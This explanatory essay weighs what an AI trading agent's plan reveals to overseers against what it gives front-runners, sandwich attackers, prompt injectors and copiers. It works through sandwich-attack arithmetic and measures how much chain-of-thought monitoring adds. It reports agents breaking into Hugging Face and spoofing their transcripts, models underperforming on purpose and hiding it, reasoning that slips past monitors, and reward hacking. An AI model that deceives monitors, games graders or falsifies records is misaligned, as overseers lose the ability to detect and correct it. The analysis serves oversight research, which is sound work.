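# Agent plans that overseers can read and adversaries can exploit

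## Who reads an agent's plan, and why their interests conflict

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for someone, such as trading, buying or running software, with little step-by-step supervision. Many agents write out a plan before they act. Reading the plan gives overseers a chance to stop a bad action before it happens, but it also helps anyone who would profit from knowing what the agent will do next.

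Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its digital tokens on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agent has to swap 200 units of one token for another so that the company can pay a supplier on Friday. Before trading, it posts its plan publicly. The company's compliance officer reads the plan, checks the trade against policy and approves it. Traders on the same exchange also read the plan, and some of them buy the second token first, which raises the price the agent has to pay. The increase depends on the size of the trade and the depth of the market.

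The company is the principal, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The compliance officer is an overseer, someone entitled to check the agent and stop it. The model's developer, an auditor or a regulator could also be an overseer. The traders who buy ahead are adversaries, which here means only that they profit by using the plan against the principal. They need not wish the company any harm. One person can be both an overseer and an adversary, as when a compliance officer with a private trading account uses the plan to buy ahead of the company.

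Some overseers can see much of what an agent does before anyone decides to disclose anything. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out that the deployer, the firm that runs the agent and serves it to users, can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs. An exchange or a bank sees only the requests that reach it.

### What a plan contains

Here, a plan is any record of what an agent intends to do. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of AI agents and blockchains, gives a short example: swap token A for at least X of token B before deadline D. The plan leaves outside services, called "solvers", to work out how to make the trade.

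Working agents often write much more. In October 2025 the startup Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives with real money. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces one order from Anthropic's Claude. The order specified the coin (bitcoin), the direction, the quantity (0.62), the leverage (20 times), and the prices at which the model would take its profit ($111,000) or cut its loss ($106,361). It also included a market signal that would void the trade, a confidence score and a short justification. Nof1 had added the justification, the confidence score and the exit plan because they improved performance. So an agent may produce a detailed plan even where nobody has asked for oversight.

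Different readers use different parts of such a document. For the 200-unit swap the parts look like this:

| Part of the plan | In the 200-unit swap | Use to an overseer | Use to an adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent, for which company, run by whom | Trace an action to someone responsible | Single out a large or predictable trader |
| Goal | Pay a supplier in the second token by Friday | Judge whether the task is legitimate and the action serves it | Learn that the company has to buy, and by when |
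| Next action | Swap 200 units on a named exchange at 14:00 | Approve or block it | Buy first |
| Limits | The highest price the agent will pay | Check it against policy; interrupt a breach | Push the price up to the limit and stop there |
| Reasons | The agent chose the exchange from one website's prices | Catch an error or a deception | Learn which website to tamper with; copy the method |
| Record | The agent's last 20 swaps | Investigate; find patterns that no single trade shows | Predict the next swap |

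### What overseers do with the parts

Approving a plan mostly requires knowing the goal, the next action and the limits, and software can do much of this work. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a "bounded execution assistant" that forms a swap request, collects quotes and stores an explanation of the route it chose. The principal confines it to approved assets and protocols, and the wallet caps its exposure, so the wallet can reject an oversized trade without anyone reading the assistant's reasons.

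To interrupt an agent, an overseer must be able to see what it is doing while it works. Chan and colleagues suggest that a deployer could pause an unusually large transaction until the user confirms it, much as banks hold payments they suspect of fraud. The deployer can do this kind of monitoring without keeping a log, which matters to business customers who worry about confidentiality.

People also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code, its coding agent, let it act without approving each step in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among experienced users. Experienced users also interrupt more often, according to a summary circulated by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. These findings come from coding, not trading, but they suggest that a plan helps experienced overseers more by showing early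 signs that something is going wrong than by listing the next actions to approve.

Those signs often appear in the reasons. A language model's reasons usually take the form of a chain of thought, the text the model writes while working towards an answer or action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) rates monitoring this text as the best tool now available for detecting deception or scheming. It adds that training a model to be more capable can make the text harder for people to read, which would weaken every control that relies on it.

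### Four adversaries

A front-runner acts on knowledge of someone's pending action before it takes effect. To do this, the front-runner needs to know little more than the agent's next action. The agent's price limit also helps, because it shows how far the price can rise before the agent's trade cancels. The front-runner has no interest in why the company needs the tokens.

A bargaining counterparty has almost the opposite needs. If the company asks a dealer to quote for the whole swap, the dealer already knows the next action because it is part of it. But the dealer doesn't know the company's reservation price, the worst price the company would accept. A dealer who learns that price and the Friday deadline has little reason to offer a better one.

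A prompt injector wants to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as websites, documents and emails (Fortune, 2025). In an example OpenAI gives users, a person asks an agent to answer overnight emails and it sends bank statements to the attacker. An injector benefits from knowing which sources the agent consults and what sort of text sways it, and the agent's stated reasons can reveal both. When OpenAI built an automated attacker to test its Atlas browser, it let the attacker read the defending agent's reasoning, which the company does not show to outside users. OpenAI expected this to give its attacker an "asymmetric advantage" over real ones. Publishing the reasoning would presumably reduce that advantage.

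The last adversary is a rival who copies the model and may not care about the 200 units. This rival collects reasons and records in bulk for distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs or reasoning. A cruder rival copies only the trading strategy. In May, ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported a prediction by Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, that when AI trading strategies start working "you will not hear about it for a while". There was little worth copying at that point. In a later set of Nof1's contests, models made a profit in six of 32 results.

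### Before, during and after the action

The front-runner can exploit the plan only until the swap executes. In *Explicability?*, a survey of research on how agents reveal or hide their intentions, Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2019) say more generally that most of the motive for obscuring a plan disappears once the agent has carried it out. They are rightly less sure that this holds for goals. If the company pays the same supplier every Friday, last week's price limit is a fair guess at this week's, and a dealer will remember it. The copier loses nothing by waiting, because old reasoning is still training data. Publishing a plan late therefore stops the front-runner on that one trade but still gives the other adversaries much of what they wanted.

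An agent's plan can stay in force for many hours. Claude held a bitcoin position for 15 hours and 44 minutes and kept to its exit plan through 443 consecutive evaluations. Anyone who had the plan would have known that whole time where the agent meant to sell. The position, worth about $67,000, was surely too small to make moving the bitcoin market worthwhile, but a large fund that published the same fields would be taking a real risk.

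A two-step action creates a similar gap. *When AI Agents Meet MEV* (Ye, Xu and Wu, 2026) considers an agent that buys a token on one blockchain, sends it across a "bridge" to another and sells it there. The transfer is public, so an attacker can infer the coming sale and take a position before the tokens arrive. The paper cites an average delay of 242 seconds for trades that use a bridge, compared with nine seconds for traders who already hold funds on both chains.

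An overseer can approve or interrupt an action only before it is complete, and nobody can reverse a finished trade on a blockchain. Investigation starts after the action is complete. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from the evaluation group METR worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked, and not to steal the answers. It is hard to see how anyone could have determined the agents' aim from the break-in alone. According to The Decoder, METR also wants future investigations to establish how an agent's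 reasoning changed over the course of an incident.

A record is this useful only if it is accurate. The agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

### The public, the counterparty and the named overseer

A principal can control both when to disclose a plan and who sees it. It can show the plan to the public, to the counterparty in a deal, or only to a named overseer, and it can give each a different version. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts with METR's investigators, who had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty quotations in the public report, citing intellectual property, so it was probably worried about readers who might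 copy its work. METR paraphrased some of the other passages.

Chan and colleagues describe several levels of access for overseers. An overseer might receive totals, records without names, or records that identify the user. The overseer might hold every record, run only approved searches, or have to justify requests for particular records. They recommend the least access that lets the overseer do the job.

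Even a record of past conduct may be unsafe to show to everyone. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, tested a similar kind of disclosure in 4,320 games among AI agents. Each game had five players and 15 rounds. In every round, each player received ten points and chose how many to put into a shared pool that benefited all of them. One player, the leader, could fine the others, who could offer the leader payments. In some games, all the agents saw the history of contributions, offers, acceptances and fines. Showing the history had a mixed effect on contributions, but it significantly reduced the group's earnings when one player was an adversary who held back contributions and offered the leader a minimal bribe.

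The players who read that history could not dismiss the leader or expel the adversary, and could do little more than change their own contributions. An overseer, by contrast, can stop what the record reveals, so the result counts against disclosure to all participants but has little bearing on disclosure to a compliance officer.

### Stated plans and inferred plans

Even if the company took its page down, its pending blockchain transactions could still reveal the plan. They wait in the mempool, the pool of submitted transactions that the network has not yet executed. Anyone can watch a public mempool, and Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, advises agents to treat it as adversarial.

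Past behaviour can reveal a trade even earlier. Ye and colleagues simulated an agent that traded at regular intervals in similar amounts, and an attacker who saw its last 20 trades. Using only medians and majority votes, the attacker predicted the timing and route of the next trade every time. The success rate fell to 54% when the agent varied its behaviour moderately and to under 8% at the maximum setting, though the randomness also reduced the agent's profit somewhat. The simulated agent followed a very simple routine, so the 100% success rate is best read as the result for a trader who makes no effort to hide their pattern.

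Overseers can use inference too. A stated plan may be wrong or dishonest, and one way to find out is to compare it with what the agent does.

Researchers in automated planning have terms for what an observer can infer from an agent's behaviour. In the definitions that Chakraborti and colleagues collect, behaviour is *legible* if it narrows down the agent's possible goals, *predictable* if it narrows down the possible plans for a given goal, and *explicable* if it matches what the observer expected. *Obfuscation* instead keeps several goals or plans plausible, while some forms of *deception* make a false goal look more likely than the true one. Formal models express these properties as quantities that a planner can raise or lower. From here on, *legible* has a broader meaning and describes any plan or behaviour from which an observer can work out what the agent is trying to do.

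An agent's behavior can be predictable without being legible, and the difference matters for the 200-unit swap. A trader who notices that the agent buys every Friday at 14:00 can buy at 13:59 without knowing about the supplier. The compliance officer needs to know about the supplier, because a regular payment may still be going to the wrong person.

### The order of decisions

Someone deciding what the agent should disclose does best to start by asking what the overseer would do with each part of the plan, and by when. If nobody will read the reasons before the trade, there is no case for releasing them before then. The next step is to ask what an adversary would gain from the same part at the same moment. If both would gain, the choice of channel matters, and the options include a delay, a summary or a private route to the overseer. The last step is to check for leaks, including side channels,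 which are observable behaviour, such as timing, that reveals hidden information.

In the company's case, the first two steps conflict, because the compliance officer and the front-runner both need the next action and the price limit before the trade. Delaying publication would keep this information from both, so the company needs a channel that only the officer can read. It also needs a private way to submit the trade, because traders can learn from a swap in a public mempool much of what the company has just taken off its page.

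## Measuring what an overseer gains from the plan

The company's compliance officer can already see what the agent does. Showing the officer the agent's reasons as well helps only if the officer then catches harm they would have missed by seeing the actions alone. The company can measure that gain before it decides what to disclose.

To measure the gain, the company needs a monitor, usually a second AI model that reads an agent's work and flags whatever looks suspicious, and a set of tasks where it already knows which ones went wrong. It runs the same monitor over those tasks with only the agent's actions, then with only the agent's reasoning, and then with both. The *uplift* is how much detection improves when the monitor sees the reasoning as well as the actions.

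A monitor that flags everything will catch every bad swap, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. The company therefore picks a share of honest swaps that its staff can review, say 1%, and in each run sets the monitor's cut-off to flag that share.

### A worked example

Suppose the company now runs many agents, which make 10,000 legitimate swaps a month. For the test, it adds 200 harmful ones, such as payments to an address that someone has altered. All the numbers here are invented.

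| What the monitor can read | Harmful swaps caught (of 200) | Detection rate | Honest swaps flagged (of 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 80 | 40% | 100 |
| Reasoning only | 110 | 55% | 100 |
| Actions and reasoning | 150 | 75% | 100 |

The uplift is 35 percentage points. With 200 harmful swaps, the margin of error is roughly 9 points. With only 20 swaps, the margin would be about 29 points, so the true uplift could be anywhere between 6 and 64 points.

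Reading the agent's reasoning can also save staff work. If the actions-only monitor could catch the same 75% of harmful swaps by flagging 5% of honest ones, staff would have to review 500 false alarms instead of 100.

The reasoning-only run helps explain the result. If its detection rate is low, the reasoning contains little useful information. If the rate is high but the uplift is small, the actions already revealed the same information. The company can test any other part of the plan in the same way, for instance by adding the price limit or the goal to the actions and leaving out the reasons.

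Published studies often use a different score. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which tested 12 models, takes the geometric mean of sensitivity (the share of bad cases caught) and specificity (the share of good cases left alone). OpenAI reports the square of that mean, which is the two shares multiplied together. On OpenAI's version, the example's monitor with both kinds of evidence scores 0.74 (0.75 × 0.99), while the actions-only monitor, with five times as many false alarms, scores 0.71. The score is reasonable for comparing models, but a compliance team could learn very little from it about its workload.

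### What published tests have found

The case for giving monitors an agent's reasoning dates mostly from 2025. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) proposed monitoring this reasoning to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. The alternative, having people check agents' work by hand, was unlikely to scale. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) called the method promising but imperfect, and warned that it might be fragile.

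At the end of that year, *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues introduced a systematic suite of tests that OpenAI now uses on its own models. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In some tests, the task includes a hint, and the monitor must say whether it changed the model's answer. In others, the problem has few possible solutions, and the monitor must identify the steps the model took. In the rest, the monitor must answer a question about the outcome, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task. These outcome tests matter most to someone overseeing an agent, because a monitor that can identify which theorem a model used might still fail to detect that an agent stole something.

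OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the suite to a model the company released in September. Monitors that read the reasoning, with or without the actions, did substantially better than monitors that read only the actions. They also generally did better when the model wrote more.

That average covers very different kinds of harm. OpenAI's tests indicate that many highly destructive actions are incriminating enough for a monitor to flag without seeing the agent's reasoning. The reasoning helps more when a bad action looks like an honest mistake. For example, if an agent does poor work on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it was incapable or failing on purpose.

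A monitor can also perform well when the uplift is zero. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave models factual questions with a hint that cited an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor correctly identified which answers the hint had changed. A simple rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Without that comparison, the monitor's success would have seemed to show that the reasoning was useful.

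### Five conditions for useful reasoning

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list five conditions that must hold for reasoning to help a monitor. They treat the conditions as a chain, so if an early one fails, the later ones don't matter.

A monitor can rely on a model's written reasoning only if the model couldn't do the task without it. If the model can do a harmful task without writing anything down, the monitor may have nothing to read, and even a long trace offers little assurance. Some research models already reason in internal numerical states instead of text, and ordinary models are getting better at answering without reasoning in text first.

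A plan has to be readable to help an overseer. Some models drift into a private shorthand, and in one incident report OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" beside extracts from its agents' reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest scoring readability from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), using an AI grader that developers have calibrated against human ratings.

It has to be faithful, meaning that the text reflects the computation that produced the answer. The model may instead have settled on the answer already and written a justification afterwards. It may need the extra computing steps that come with writing, while the words themselves say nothing about what it is computing. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each failure needs its own test:

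- To find after-the-fact justifications, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- To find empty text, they alter the reasoning and check whether the model's performance drops as it should.
- To find hidden information, they reword the reasoning without changing its apparent meaning. A drop in performance then suggests that the exact wording mattered.

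A monitor may miss harm because it is too weak, because it colludes with the agent, or because a biased account misleads it. Its instructions also matter. When OpenAI told an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to do badly on a quiz and hide it, a monitor built to look for this in the reasoning caught nearly every case. But the first layer of OpenAI's general production monitor caught almost none, even though it had the whole record.

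Finally, an overseer has to learn more from the reasoning and actions together than from the actions alone. This uplift can shrink because the text has become less informative or because action monitors have improved. It could conceivably fall below zero. In one test, GPT-6 Astra presented a forbidden change as a narrow, permitted experiment, and a monitor with access to both the actions and the reasoning let it pass. Davies and Bearman sensibly want developers to include misleading reasoning when they measure uplift.

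The audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report uplift, but they use different tasks and metrics, so their results are hard to compare. None of the three fully reports the other four indicators.

### Whether the reasoning must be faithful

Faithfulness is the condition that sceptics question most, since a trace can look like careful reasoning and have little to do with how the model got its answer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models on artificial arithmetic problems in which a program could check every step. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid working. More than half of those invalid traces had correct syntax and arithmetic, and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities. Models trained on working copied from unrelated problems never produced a valid trace,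 yet they answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly the short ones.

The models were tiny by current standards, and the study measured whether their working was valid, not whether it was faithful. Still, the results make it hard to treat a plausible trace as proof of anything.

Li and colleagues accept that visible reasoning may be unfaithful, but they argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. They had models analyse computer code for security flaws. Suppressing one internal signal linked to identifying a flaw changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random signals. This is modest evidence that the stated reasoning corresponded to something the model used. A jury of three AI models then judged the analyses, with access to the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. For the main model, the jury matched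 the human labels 42% of the time, while calling every analysis correct would have matched them 53% of the time. Across analyses from three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones.

The material seems to have contained usable information, because a human expert who was given the same material agreed moderately well with the original labels. In the study with the authority hint, by contrast, the monitor succeeded, but seven attempts to isolate a compact internal cause of the behaviour failed, so the faithfulness of the reasoning remained unverified.

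The compliance officer therefore cannot use a test of faithfulness in place of a test of detection. The company can measure uplift without first working out how the model thinks. But if the text is only loosely connected to the computation, a good result on familiar swaps may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. In Puduppully and colleagues' models, the gap between right answers and valid working widened as the problems became harder than those in training.

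*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, from Google DeepMind's safety team, responds to this worry. It argues that reasoning is often unfaithful on easy tasks, where the model does not need it, but that the text should be informative on difficult tasks because the model has to work through the problem in writing. This is a good argument as long as dangerous tasks remain too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

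### GPT-6 Astra

GPT-6 Astra's results weaken that argument. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, estimated that the model could solve 30.9-minute maths problems half the time without writing any reasoning, up from 3.6-minute problems for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute said, however, that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data.

OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in Astra's monitorability. Even when nobody told Astra to hide anything, it tended to write shorter reasoning that left out or softened the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes it wrote almost nothing. Where it wrote more, most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closed. A few tests were exceptions, including some health questions in which a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale.

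Astra's actions were easier to monitor than its predecessor's, though in one test this was only because Astra hid confidential figures more clumsily. Monitors with access to both actions and reasoning generally did worse on Astra than on its predecessor. Both changes reduced the uplift from access to the reasoning.

Astra also has much more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol or the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI gave models instructions about the form of their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is an early warning that monitoring could fail, but it is not yet a failure. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that the relationship between control and monitorability varied with the kind of control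 and the kind of test.

Direct tests of evasion gave mixed results:

| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor with reasoning only | Monitor with the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted server, with no mention of monitoring | Caught every successful attack | Caught every successful attack |
| Attack the server, knowing that a monitor reads its reasoning | Caught substantially fewer | Caught every successful attack |
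| Do badly on a quiz about dangerous knowledge and hide it | Caught under 11% | Caught close to none |
| Do badly on coding tasks and hide it | Caught none | Caught 2.1% |

The table cannot give an exact uplift because the monitors in its two columns are not matched in the last two rows. Still, the full record was enough when the harm was blatant, whatever Astra wrote, and neither monitor was much use when the harm was subtle and Astra was trying to hide it. Disclosing the agent's reasoning is therefore likely to help most when the harm is subtle and the agent is not trying to conceal it, which probably describes most mistakes and many shortcuts, but not determined deception.

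These findings have an important limit, because much of the evidence comes from tests in which the model was told to misbehave or to evade monitoring. Such tests show that it can hide its reasoning, but not that it tends to. The server test is a partial exception, because OpenAI ordered the attack but not the evasion, and Astra wrote much less once it knew about the monitor. Telling it about monitoring had no such effect in the quiz. Astra also could not conceal long chains of reasoning. When OpenAI gave it hard maths problems to solve in secret while it wrote code, a monitor looking for irrelevant maths found the work every time.

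OpenAI released Astra partly because it appeared better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, a monitor flagged it 34 times for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model that is harder to monitor will draw fewer flags for the same conduct. This may account for some of the drop, though probably not most of it, because serious actions tend to be visible even without the model's reasoning.

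Other developers have noticed similar changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though its reasoning remained readable and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models.

### Why nobody should polish the reasoning

Training can make what a model writes diverge from what it does. Suppose a developer rewards an agent for finishing tasks and penalises any reasoning that mentions cheating. The agent can avoid the penalty by not cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If cheating still earns the task reward, training reinforces cheating without mentioning it, because that scores highest. The agent then keeps cheating, but its reasoning no longer shows it. Davies and Bearman, citing Baker and colleagues, warn that penalising particular content in the reasoning can have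 this effect.

OpenAI says this is why it aims to avoid "strong optimization pressure" on its models' reasoning. Avoiding that pressure may be necessary, but it was not enough to keep Astra easy to monitor. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly grade Astra's reasoning directly, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training. The company is investigating the cause.

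Reasoning written for the public would come under similar pressure. Customers like explanations that sound calm and competent, lawyers want nothing embarrassing in them, and whoever tunes the agent will try to please both. A company that doesn't train models can still cause a milder version of the problem by choosing the prompt or supplier whose explanations read best.

Even without such tuning, editing can remove what an overseer needs. Li and colleagues point out that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking in the original reasoning, and that an explanation for users may favour persuasion over accuracy. It is safer to give the overseer the raw reasoning, which nobody grades for appearance, and to write a separate explanation for everyone else. Model providers also have commercial reasons to keep the raw reasoning from users.

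### Would monitoring have stopped the Hugging Face break-in?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes them as "highly explicit" in their reasoning when they tried to deceive the automated graders. OpenAI already had monitors that read reasoning but had not switched them on for the cybersecurity tests in which the incident happened.

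OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states that the company's current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The breach began on July 11, and OpenAI started investigating after a security alert on July 19, so the system would have given more than eight days' extra warning. Lead time matters as much as the detection rate to an overseer who wants to interrupt an agent.

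Davies and Bearman say, more cautiously, that monitoring would "likely" have caught the activity. That is the better reading, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, and an attack is easier to detect once it has been studied.

The incident is also better evidence for monitoring in general than for the added benefit of reading agents' reasoning. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI tested a separate system, which reviews agents' requests to use tools, on a sample of records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record. Reading the agents' reasoning might have given an earlier or clearer warning, but OpenAI has not published the comparison that would show how much earlier or clearer.

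Somebody also has to act on the warning. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27, two weeks before the breach. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents using an improvised message board, but the leaders handling a related security incident in early July did not know the board existed. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

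### How large the benefit has to be

No single percentage can settle whether a disclosure is worthwhile. An uplift of two points might justify a great deal if the agent could empty the company's accounts, and an uplift of 40 points might justify nothing if the worst possible error costs ten dollars. The company has to turn the uplift into money, or into whatever else it stands to lose:

monthly benefit = harmful actions per month × uplift × share of alerts acted on in time × loss per harmful action

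In the invented example, if two swaps a month are harmful, each costs $30,000, and the officer stops 80% of the ones that the monitor catches, an uplift of 35 points is worth 2 × 0.35 × 0.8 × $30,000, or $16,800 a month. The cost of false alarms doesn't affect this figure because the test held them equal. Given the margin of error, a careful company would use the lower end of the range, 26 points, which gives about $12,500 a month.

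That is the most the company should be willing to lose to adversaries. If it published the reasons for all 10,000 swaps, the benefit would cover a loss of only $1.25 per swap, or 0.025% of an average trade of $5,000. If it showed the reasons only to the officer, it would lose money only when they leaked. If a leak cost $200,000, showing them to the officer would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a leak stayed below about 6% a month.

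The uplift in this calculation should be measured on the harms the company fears, in tests where the agent knows about the monitor. If the uplift fell to 5 points under those conditions, the benefit would drop to $2,400 a month, and a test with 200 harmful swaps could not distinguish the uplift from zero. The company would then have no case for publishing the reasons, and would need a larger test to justify even the private channel on these grounds.

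## Measuring what an adversary gains: front-running a visible trade

If the company published its agent's reasons for all 10,000 monthly swaps, it could afford to lose only $1.25 per swap to adversaries. For most disclosures, nobody can predict the loss. Trades on a blockchain exchange are an exception because the exchange sets its prices by a public formula, so anyone can calculate the value of knowing about a trade before it happens.

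### How the exchange sets its price

Many blockchain exchanges use an automated market maker instead of matching buyers with sellers. An automated market maker is a program that holds a pool of two tokens and trades with anyone, at a price that depends on the amount of each token in the pool. Under the constant-product rule, a trade must leave the product of the two amounts unchanged. Version 2 of Uniswap, a large exchange of this kind, uses this rule and adds a small fee.

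Suppose the pool holds 10,000 units of token A and 10,000 of token B, so the product is 100 million. The company pays in 200 A. The pool now has 10,200 A, so it must keep 100,000,000 ÷ 10,200 = 9,803.92 B, and the company receives the other 196.08 B. In general, if the pool holds X of token A and Y of token B, a payment of q units of A buys

B received = Y × q / (X + q)

At the starting price of one for one, 200 A would have bought 200 B. The company got 3.92 fewer because its own purchase made B scarcer in the pool. The next buyer pays about 1.04 A for each B, and a sandwich attack exploits that price increase.

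Other people may trade in the pool before the company's order executes, so the company can't be sure what it will receive. It sets a slippage tolerance, the largest shortfall in output it will accept before the trade cancels. With a tolerance of 1%, the company accepts no less than 194.12 B.

### Bots that watch pending trades

Researchers began measuring this kind of exploitation in the late 2010s. In *Flash Boys 2.0*, Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) studied bots that watched for orders on Ethereum, a large blockchain, and submitted their own with a higher fee. At the time, miners decided the order of transactions and generally put those with the highest fees first. The bots also bid against each other, and in one contest two of them made four bids in 1.7 seconds.

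The study measured only a narrow class of trades, in which a bot made a guaranteed profit within a single transaction, but even from these bots had earned more than $6 million. In one example, a trader had offered to buy a token at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a typing error. Daian and colleagues introduced the term "miner extractable value" for the profit that miners could take, for instance by choosing the order of transactions.

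A year later, the investment firm Paradigm published *Ethereum is a Dark Forest*, in which Robinson and Konstantopoulos (2020) described losing money to such a bot. Someone had mistakenly sent tokens worth about $12,000 to a Uniswap contract. Anyone could withdraw them with one simple command, but nobody did during the roughly eight hours they sat in public view.

Robinson wanted to recover the tokens for their owner. He worried about "generalized frontrunners", bots that copy any profitable pending transaction and put in their own address. He and several engineers disguised the withdrawal and split it into two transactions meant to execute together. Under time pressure, they let the second slip into a later block. Within seconds of the second transaction reaching the mempool, someone had taken the tokens, almost certainly using a bot.

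The opportunity had been public all evening, but the pending transaction revealed it. This kind of bot runs a pending transaction and copies it if it makes a profit. It doesn't need information about whose tokens they are or why anyone wants them.

### A sandwich attack on the 200-unit swap

A sandwich attack is more elaborate than copying. The attacker buys B just before the company does, lets the company's purchase push the price up further, and then sells. The pending transaction contains everything the attacker needs to know, including the pair of tokens, the direction, the size and the tolerance.

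The profit rises with the size of the first purchase, so the attacker wants to buy as much as possible. But if the attacker buys too much, the company's trade cancels and there is no second rise in price to sell into. Lin, Li and Lai (2026), in *How Much Must a Private Mempool Hide?*, give the exact limit for a pool without fees. If t is the tolerance, the largest possible front-run, a, satisfies

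(X + a) × (X + a + q) = X × (X + q) / (1 − t)

For the company's trade, the right-hand side is 10,000 × 10,200 ÷ 0.99, or about 103,030,303, which makes a equal to 50.88. The attack then goes as follows:

| Step | Pays in | Receives | A in the pool | B in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | | | 10,000.00 | 10,000.00 |
| Attacker buys | 50.88 A | 50.62 B | 10,050.88 | 9,949.38 |
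| Company buys | 200.00 A | 194.12 B | 10,250.88 | 9,755.26 |
| Attacker sells | 50.62 B | 52.92 A | 10,197.96 | 9,805.88 |

The attacker makes 2.04 A, a return of 4% in a few seconds. The company gets exactly the minimum it said it would accept, 1.96 B less than it would have received without the attack. At the final price, those 1.96 B are worth 2.04 A, so the attacker's gain is the company's loss. The formula for the profit is

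profit = t × q × (X + q) / (X + t × q)

When a trade is small compared with the pool, this is close to t × q, the tolerance multiplied by the trade size. In effect, the company has published the most it is willing to lose, and the attacker has taken all of it.

Competition between attackers doesn't reduce the company's loss. Lin and colleagues model several equally capable traders bidding for the right to surround the order, and find that the winning bid equals the entire expected profit. That money goes to whoever sells the position in the queue.

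Fees reduce the attacker's profit. An attacker who pays 0.3% on each of the two trades keeps about 1.7 A instead of 2.04. More generally, the attacker gains about 2 × a × q / X from the company's effect on the price and pays about 2 × a × the fee rate, so the attack is profitable only if q is larger than the fee rate times X. In this pool, attacks on trades below about 30 units would lose money. A $5,000 trade would be safe in a pool with more than about $1.7 million of token A, even if the attacker had no other costs.

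These attacks are nevertheless common. Lin and colleagues cite a count of 60,946 sandwich attacks in 210,000 Ethereum blocks, or about a month's worth.

A sandwich at the full 1% costs the company about $50 on its average swap of $5,000. That is 40 times what the company could afford to lose per swap, so publishing would stop being worthwhile once attackers caught more than one swap in 40. But this loss counts against publishing the plan only if the trade would otherwise have stayed hidden. If the company uses the public mempool, attackers can already see the order, and a published plan mainly gives them more time to prepare. A company that hides its trades, such as by submitting them privately, has much more to lose from publishing its plans.

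### What a partial leak is worth

The company could publish its plan with a range, such as "between 150 and 300 units", instead of the exact amount. Lin and colleagues work out how much an attacker can still gain from knowing the range. They begin with an attacker who wants a guaranteed profit and therefore needs a front-run that leaves the company's trade valid at every size in the range.

The smallest possible trade limits how much the attacker can buy. The attacker's purchase reduces a small trade's output by a larger fraction than a large trade's, because a small trade would otherwise execute close to the pool's current price, while a large trade would push the price up a good deal by itself. A purchase that leaves a 150-unit trade valid will therefore leave a 300-unit trade valid too. The attacker also earns least on the smallest trade. So the guaranteed profit depends only on the bottom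 of the range, and the attacker can calculate it by substituting that number for q in the profit formula.

The guaranteed profit is 1.52 A whether the range is 150 to 300 units or 150 to 5,000.

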